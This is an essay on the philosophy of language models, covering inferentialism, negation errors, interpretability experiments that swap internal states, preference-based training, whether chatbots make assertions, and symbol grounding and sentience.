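Psychologists have often thought that people understand a negated sentence by first representing what it would mean without "not" and then using this to decide what to exclude. Later research suggests that these steps overlap. On either view, a person uses the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain to rule it out, whereas Gemma mostly made "Madrid" less likely and "Paris" more likely.

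Training a model to correct this fault can raise its score without teaching it what "not" means. After ordinary training on example answers, Gemma changed its answer in 97% of cases on questions like those in its training, up from 58%. But it had come to rely on a few stock answers. When the most common of these was also the original answer, Gemma changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training.

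Yoon and colleagues then designed a training method that pushes the model away from an answer more strongly the more confident the model is in that answer. This raised the rate of changed answers almost as much and kept the answers varied. But in the hard cases, the rate rose only from 34% to 40%.

### Information that a network uses

These studies rely on changing a network's internal states as well as reading them. Researchers often read a state by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some feature from it. In one example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". If a probe can predict from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, the activity carries that information.

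A network may not use all the information that researchers can find in it. Someone could work out a room's temperature from the length of an iron rail, but the rail doesn't use its length for anything. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change or remove it and see how the network's behavior changes. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a language model, it became worse at choosing between "is" and "are", as expected if it had been using that information. Similarly, when Yoon and colleagues subtracted the change that "not" had produced in Gemma, the original answer came back in up to 49% of cases.

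Millière and Buckner call these two requirements the information condition and the use condition. They point out that meeting both isn't enough to make a state correct or incorrect, which also takes a theory of content, such as Dretske's or Millikan's. Given such a theory, an intervention can help explain a mistake. Suppose a model writes "The key are", and a probe classifies its state as plural. If changing the state to singular also corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

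The two conditions help apply the distinction between labels and descriptions to a network. Information that only a probe picks up is not even a label for the network, because the network does nothing with it. A state that leads to one fixed response is like the parrot's squawk. A state works like a description only if the network can draw different conclusions from it, depending on what else the network represents and what question it has to answer. Researchers therefore need to find out both whether a network uses a state and how many ways it can use it.

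### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They could then check which patterns were present while the model worked and replace one pattern with another.

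When a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing this pattern with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer expected for the new pattern after 70% of such swaps.

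Another of their experiments shows that information can be detectable in a model without the model using it for a given task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced its internal pattern for the passage's language with the pattern for another language. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell whether part of the passage was in another language. The pattern for "Spanish" was about equally easy to detect in all four tasks, but the model relied on it in only two of them.

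A decoder can also miss information that a network uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but Gurnee and colleagues found no pattern for a number. The pattern appeared only when they asked about the length of a line. The model must have kept track of the length, evidently in a form that their method doesn't pick up.

The experiment closest to an inferentialist's concerns used prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave the corresponding facts about China. A single state therefore affected several conclusions in a coordinated way. Over a larger set of topics, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked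 best for countries and worst for number words. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which may explain some of the failures.

They also suppressed the ten strongest of these patterns at each point in a text. The model could still judge whether a review was positive or a sentence grammatical, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. It seems to have kept its ability to sort while losing much of its ability to draw conclusions, though not all, because it kept most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and some of those surely require inference.

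The studies by Gurnee and colleagues are relevant to negation mainly because they told a model to ignore something. When the model was told to ignore a topic while copying out an unrelated sentence, the pattern for that topic appeared less often than when it was told to think about the topic, but more often than when the topic wasn't mentioned. "Don't think about" suppressed the pattern even less than "ignore" did. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear, so this doesn't count heavily against the models.

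The swaps between France and China test what follows from a classification, but not what it rules out. One could test this by making the same swap and checking whether the model now rejects "This country is in Europe". A model that passed such tests across many topics would be treating some classifications as excluding others, whether or not it understood them. The questions about Madrid suggest that a model might often fail, even when it has learned the relevant facts.

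## Whether language models have concepts without sentience

Brandom's imaginary parrot squawks "That's red" at red things but can infer nothing from it. A language model trained only on text is in nearly the opposite position. If a user tells it that a tomato is red, it can usually say what follows, such as that the tomato is coloured, isn't green and is probably ripe. But it has never detected a red thing through an eye or a camera, and it has no evident sensations.

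A text-only model has entry moves of one kind, because it responds to text. For example, it can report that a message is in French. But it has no way to get from a red thing to the sentence "That's red". This raises the question of whether mastering what follows from "red", and what "red" follows from, would be enough for having the concept *red*.

### Rules from one sentence to another

The philosopher Ryan Simonelli has defended an inferentialist approach to language models in talks and a 2026 paper, under the title "Sapience without Sentience". His general theory of meaning suggests why an inferentialist might think sapience doesn't need sentience. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli 2023) distinguishes two kinds of theory. A hyper-inferentialist explains the meanings of sentences using only rules that lead from sentences to other sentences. A strong inferentialist adds rules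 that lead from perceptual states to sentences, or from sentences to intentional actions. Simonelli argues that only hyper-inferentialism can work, though most philosophers think this of strong inferentialism.

He objects that strong inferentialism is circular. To state the rule for reporting that a ball is red, a theorist has to specify which perceptual state entitles someone to make the report. The natural answer is the state of seeing that the ball is red, but this uses the meaning that the rule should explain. The theorist could try to describe the state in terms of light and nerve cells, but many different mixtures of light look red, and it is hard to say why they belong together without mentioning that they look red. Still, the objection concerns how a theorist can state the rules, and people might need perception to understand "red" even if no theory can describe its role without circularity.

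A theory without rules for perception seems to leave out what "red" has to do with seeing. Simonelli answers that some inferences connect what is true with what a particular person perceives. One can infer "Anna sees that the ball is red" from "The ball is in front of Anna", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good". These are all sentences, so a text-only model could learn to make this inference without seeing the ball.

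An inferentialist who accepts this theory can argue for sapience without sentience as follows:

1. A system has the concept *red* if it has mastered the inferential role of the word "red".
2. This role consists only of rules that connect sentences with other sentences.
3. A system could master these rules by training on text, without feeling anything.
4. Therefore a system could have the concept *red* without feeling anything.

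This argument shows at most that such a system is possible. A model that repeats "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain has not fully mastered the role of "capital". But people also master concepts to different degrees, so such mistakes alone don't show that the model lacks the concept altogether.

### Inferences learned from text

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) argues that inferentialism also suits the way these models work. "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" is what Sellars called a material inference, one that is good because of what the words mean. A logician might call it incomplete, because it leaves out the premise that all apples are fruit. Engineers wrote rules of logic into older AI systems, but a language model learns this inference from texts in which people use the words.

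A model can learn bad inferences in the same way. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to inferentialism on the grounds that people may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", although danger is no part of what "brown" or "cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that this objection needs a clear line between truths of meaning and facts about the world. They point out that W. V. Quine gave reasons to doubt that such a line exists, and that models learn from both kinds of sentence with nothing to mark which is which.

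An inferentialist has to distinguish good inferences from common ones. If enough texts repeat the myth that bats are blind, a model may go from "bat" to "blind" as readily as from "apple" to "fruit". Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on how people rate the models' answers in training, but a mistake shared by all the raters would count as true under this theory.

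Names pose a more specific problem. In Brandom's account, as Arai and Tsugawa explain it, two names stand for the same thing when each can replace the other. If the morning star is a planet, so is the evening star, and vice versa. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (Ishita, 2026) discusses the reversal curse. A model that has learned in training that the mayor of some town is Ana Ruiz may be able to name the mayor but not to say what office Ana Ruiz holds. The model has learned a one-way association between those expressions, but their inferential role requires it to work both ways. It may still make the inference when the prompt contains the fact.

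### Following a rule or matching a pattern

Other inferentialists conclude that language models don't understand anything. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends and extends a paper that takes this view. Both rely on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the theory that following a rule is nothing more than behaving in a regular way. On Sambrotta's account, the argument has roughly this form:

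1. A system has concepts only if it takes part in a practice in which speakers commit themselves to claims and answer for them.
2. To take part, it must respond to norms of inference *as* norms, and not merely produce the sentences that someone who followed them would produce.
3. Training teaches a language model only which words tend to follow which.
4. Nothing that a system learns in this way amounts to responding to norms of inference.
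5. Therefore language models don't have concepts.

Premise 3 describes the task engineers set the model, but it doesn't follow that the model learns nothing else. To predict what comes after "384 + 219 =" in a text it has never seen, the model needs some way to add. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next tokens", on plausible readings, implies no fundamental limit on what a model can think or mean. They add that this doesn't show current models can think. A list of which words usually occur together also wouldn't explain very well how Gurnee and colleagues changed several of a model's answers by replacing its internal state for France.

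### Correction in training and in conversation

Engineers usually give chat models further training after they have learned to predict text. Sambrotta accepts that this training corrects the model, but he thinks it differs in kind from the way parents correct a child. Arai and Tsugawa describe the common method. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

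L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ the score of the other. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". If the reward model scores "Canberra" 1 and "Sydney" 2, L is about 1.31. If training changes these scores to 2 and 0, L falls to about 0.13. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

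The rater preferred "Canberra" because "Sydney" is wrong, so a norm of correctness did affect the training. But the formula contains only her preference. If she and the other raters had preferred "Sydney", the method would have pushed the model towards "Sydney" just as strongly. So it is unclear whether the model learns to give correct answers or answers that raters like, much as it is unclear whether the frog's brain state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Engineers can reduce this problem in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, but a program can rarely check answers about ties or tomatoes.

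A small child is in a similar position, because her parents' praise doesn't distinguish *red* from *what my parents call red*. Sambrotta would say that her parents not only mark her words right or wrong but also treat her as having made a claim she has to answer for. But at least on Sellars's account of how children learn, a one-year-old who calls a green cup "red" hasn't yet made a claim, so her parents are treating her as a speaker before she is one. Correction can therefore help turn a learner without commitments into one who has them, and premise 4 needs a reason why this couldn't happen to a model.

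One possible reason is that the child can do more with the correction than change her habits. If her father says the cup is green like the grass, she can look at the grass, and when she is older she can argue with him. Changing a model's weights doesn't give it a reason or let it object. The child's situation is more like a conversation in which a user tells the model it has made a mistake and explains why.

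One test is whether a model applies a correction to its related answers. Suppose a model has identified a mushroom as a chanterelle and suggested a recipe. The user points out that it has the sharp, crowded gills of a jack-o'-lantern, which is poisonous. The model might name the right species but leave the recipe as it was. Brandom says that speakers keep score of one another's commitments, and a speaker doing so here would notice that the model had kept a conclusion that no longer followed. If the model withdrew the recipe and also rechecked another mushroom it had identified by the same feature, it would be treating its earlier answer as a mistake, which seems to be a large part of responding to a norm as a norm.

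Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't tell us whether they withdraw a claim for the reason they state. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* points out that researchers who study whether the written steps match the computation behind an answer have mostly looked only at inputs and outputs, and have rarely tried to say how rational inference differs from other ways of reaching a decision.

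### Who answers for what a model says

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that he can claim a discount after his flight, but the airline's rules don't allow this. The passenger will complain to the airline, as he would if a ticket machine had overcharged him. At present, hardly anyone holds the model itself responsible.

This is a fact about passengers and airlines, who could behave differently. Brandom distinguishes attitudes, such as treating someone as committed to a claim, from the status of being committed. If attitudes were enough to create the status, just as a note becomes money when enough people accept it, a model could acquire commitments without changing. A user could then give it concepts by taking it seriously, which is hard to believe. If the status also requires something in the model, Sambrotta's argument should specify what, so that researchers can look for it.

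According to Sambrotta, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest that someone who makes an assertion must be open to sanction. But losing people's trust isn't enough, since people also stop trusting a broken thermometer. The sanction has to affect what the speaker does afterwards. A user's complaint can do this within a conversation, but once the conversation ends, the model usually has no memory of it unless its developers have provided one. It is also unclear who the speaker is. The same model may tell one user that a tie is green while telling another that it is blue. If the model is a single speaker, it is contradicting itself, but if each conversation has its own speaker, that speaker may exist for only ten minutes.

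Philosophers have proposed several ways to classify what chatbots produce, most of which Sambrotta rejects:

- In a *proxy assertion*, the chatbot speaks for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a minister. This fits the airline, but when someone asks a general chatbot about mushrooms, it is unclear who the chatbot speaks for.
- Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggest that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, as a child does when she is beginning to talk. Sambrotta objects that the child is already partly sensitive to norms of inference, and that a model responds only to norms about which words go together.
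- On a *make-believe* account, users treat the output as if somebody had asserted it, much as readers do with the words of a character in a novel. Sambrotta has some sympathy with this idea, and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment.

Sambrotta's objection to proto-assertion is only as strong as premise 3. An intermediate category would fit the evidence fairly well, since models trace the consequences of some claims but not others.

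The requirement that speakers answer for their claims could also exclude some people. A man with severe amnesia may forget within minutes that he called a tie green, so nobody can hold him to it the next day. But he clearly understands the word "green". Sambrotta could reply that the man answers for his claim while the conversation lasts, but a chatbot might do the same. Sambrotta could also reply that the man learned to take part in the practice before he lost his memory. The man's present understanding would then depend on his history, and we would again need to know why a model's history of correction doesn't count.

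Sambrotta is right that behaviour doesn't prove understanding, since a system could in principle give sensible answers by looking them up in an enormous list. But parents and teachers judge whether a child understands mostly by what she says and does, together with what they know about other children. If behaviour shouldn't count for models, researchers need other evidence, such as experiments that change a model's internal states.

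### Intentions and meaning

In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025), Hattangadi and Schoubye offer a simpler argument that doesn't depend on commitments. They hold that outputs have literal meanings only if the system producing them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If so, "The tomato is red" on a user's screen has no more literal meaning than the same marks made in sand by the wind.

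Hattangadi and Schoubye reject two replies to the argument. The first is that a speaker can borrow meaning from other people. A man who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because he defers to people who can, and perhaps a model's words depend on human usage in the same way. The second is that concepts get their content from their relations to one another, so no intentions are needed. Arai and Tsugawa would presumably side with the second reply. They reject a theory based on truth conditions partly because it would imply that models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. But this intuition can't settle a dispute with people who accept that conclusion.

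Rumours may be a counterexample to the first premise. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it."* summarises the philosopher Pete Wolfendale's view that a model's outputs resemble rumours, which mean something even though no single speaker's intention lies behind them. The comparison helps explain why the outputs seem meaningful to readers. But everyone who passes on a rumour intends to say something, so Hattangadi and Schoubye could answer that a rumour has too many intentions behind it rather than none.

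The second premise depends on what an intention is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, approaches the question by asking whether models have internal representations and dispositions to act. If an intention consists of such states and dispositions, researchers can investigate whether a model has any, but if it requires consciousness, they first have to find out whether the model is conscious. In either case, meaningless outputs wouldn't prove that the model has no concepts, since it might have them and fail to express them.

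In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. Leighton thinks the answer depends on which theory of meaning and speech one adopts. A theory based on speakers' intentions may imply that the model has said nothing, while one based on the role of sentences in public practice may imply that it has said something. So people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it speaks.

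Some practical questions don't depend on the choice of theory, such as whether a user can rely on a model's answer. Poibeau notes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model's words might refer to Paris and France even when its claims about them are false or change from one occasion to the next. He therefore recommends paying more attention to assertion and accountability than to reference.

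### Symbol grounding

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a system could mean anything to the system itself, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad holds that some symbols have to be connected to things through the senses and action, and that other symbols can then inherit this connection. For example, a girl who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out her first zebra if somebody tells her that zebras look like horses with stripes.

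A text-only model seems to have no words that it already understands and could use to learn others. A hyper-inferentialist can answer that the model's training texts contain far more than definitions. People blind from birth learn from other people that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that red is more like orange than like green. It would be strange to deny that they have the concept *red*, though sighted people know something about red that they don't.

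Harnad can reply that blind people have other senses. They have felt warm and round things and handled tomatoes, so their word "red" is connected with words that are already grounded. Their case shows that someone can have a colour concept without seeing colours, but it doesn't show that a system could have concepts if it had no senses at all. This reply is sound, so the example supports a weaker claim than the hyper-inferentialist needs.

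In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) accept that statistical patterns in texts reflect meaning, but only part of it, because people do much more with language than write. On this view, a text-only model could handle the part of the meaning of "red" that appears in written language but lack the part that comes from, say, picking tomatoes with someone. This allows for understanding between all and nothing, but leaves open whether the part in the texts is enough for a concept.

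### Adding images and tools

Many current models, like LLaVA, accept images as well as text, so they can respond to a photograph of a tomato with "That's red". Arai and Tsugawa point out that a text-only model could fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while a model that also takes images could fit both.

A colour detector connected to a system that already handled inferences would have both components of Brandom's account, but the two also need to affect each other. John the tie seller learned not to say what the electric light inclined him to say. To test a model for this, an experimenter could show it a photograph of a blue scarf that looks green under a lamp and ask what colour the scarf is. She could then tell the model about the lamp and see whether it distinguishes the colour the scarf looks from the colour it is. She would also need scarves that are green, in case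 the model has learned to change its answer whenever someone mentions a lamp. And she should use unfamiliar objects and kinds of lighting, because the training texts may well include Sellars's story.

A model given a photograph of a tie has less to work with than John had in his shop, because he could carry the tie outside and the model has only the picture it was sent. If the model can operate a camera, it can take another picture in better light. Systems that use tools in this way also have exit moves, because their output can start a program, place an order or move a robot's arm.

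Suppose a model writes a program and claims that it works. It runs the program, receives an error message, withdraws the claim and corrects the mistake. Running the program revealed the mistake without a rater having to express a preference. Since the error message is text, even a text-only model can have entry and exit moves for programs, though it has none for tomatoes. Grounding may therefore differ from one subject to another, and asking whether "the model" has concepts may be too general.

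Entry and exit moves aren't enough by themselves, since a thermostat has something like both. The programming model does more, because the error message counts against something it claimed and can lead it to reconsider other parts of the program. It also keeps working towards a result and changes its method when one fails, which makes it more plausible that it has intentions. The example does less to answer Sambrotta, who could say that the company running the model is answerable for the program and the model isn't.

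Harnad would require more than images and tools. A system passes his T2 test if nobody could tell it from a person by exchanging messages. To pass T3, a robot must also be able to do whatever people can do with the things they talk about, and keep this up for a lifetime. No model that looks at photographs and runs programs comes close to passing T3. But T3 tests the whole range of human abilities, and a system might need much less to ground the single word "red".

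### What would remain open about feeling

A model's ability to take in photographs doesn't show that anything looks red to it. Proof that the model had concepts would show that it has, or once had, sensations only if concepts require sensations. We would have to decide whether they do before we could use the model's concepts as evidence that it feels. A model without concepts might still have sensations, since a newborn can presumably feel hungry without having the concept of hunger.

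In Freethink's *If we want artificial “superintelligence,” it may need to feel pain*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch says that AI might surpass human intelligence without any sentience. He adds that we also can't rule out that intelligence at that level requires some sentience.

Harnad thinks that even complete grounding wouldn't explain feeling. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 exchange on his website, he mentions a stricter test, T4, which also compares what happens inside the robot with what happens inside a person. He thinks that if nothing could pass T3 for a lifetime without passing at least some of T4, our grounds for crediting a robot with a mind would be closer to those we have for other people, but we still wouldn't know how or why anything feels.

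A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence of what it feels, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. If the hyper-inferentialists are right, a model could have the concept *pain* without ever having been in pain. It could infer that someone with a broken leg is probably in pain and needs help, and it could write "I am in pain" where a person would.
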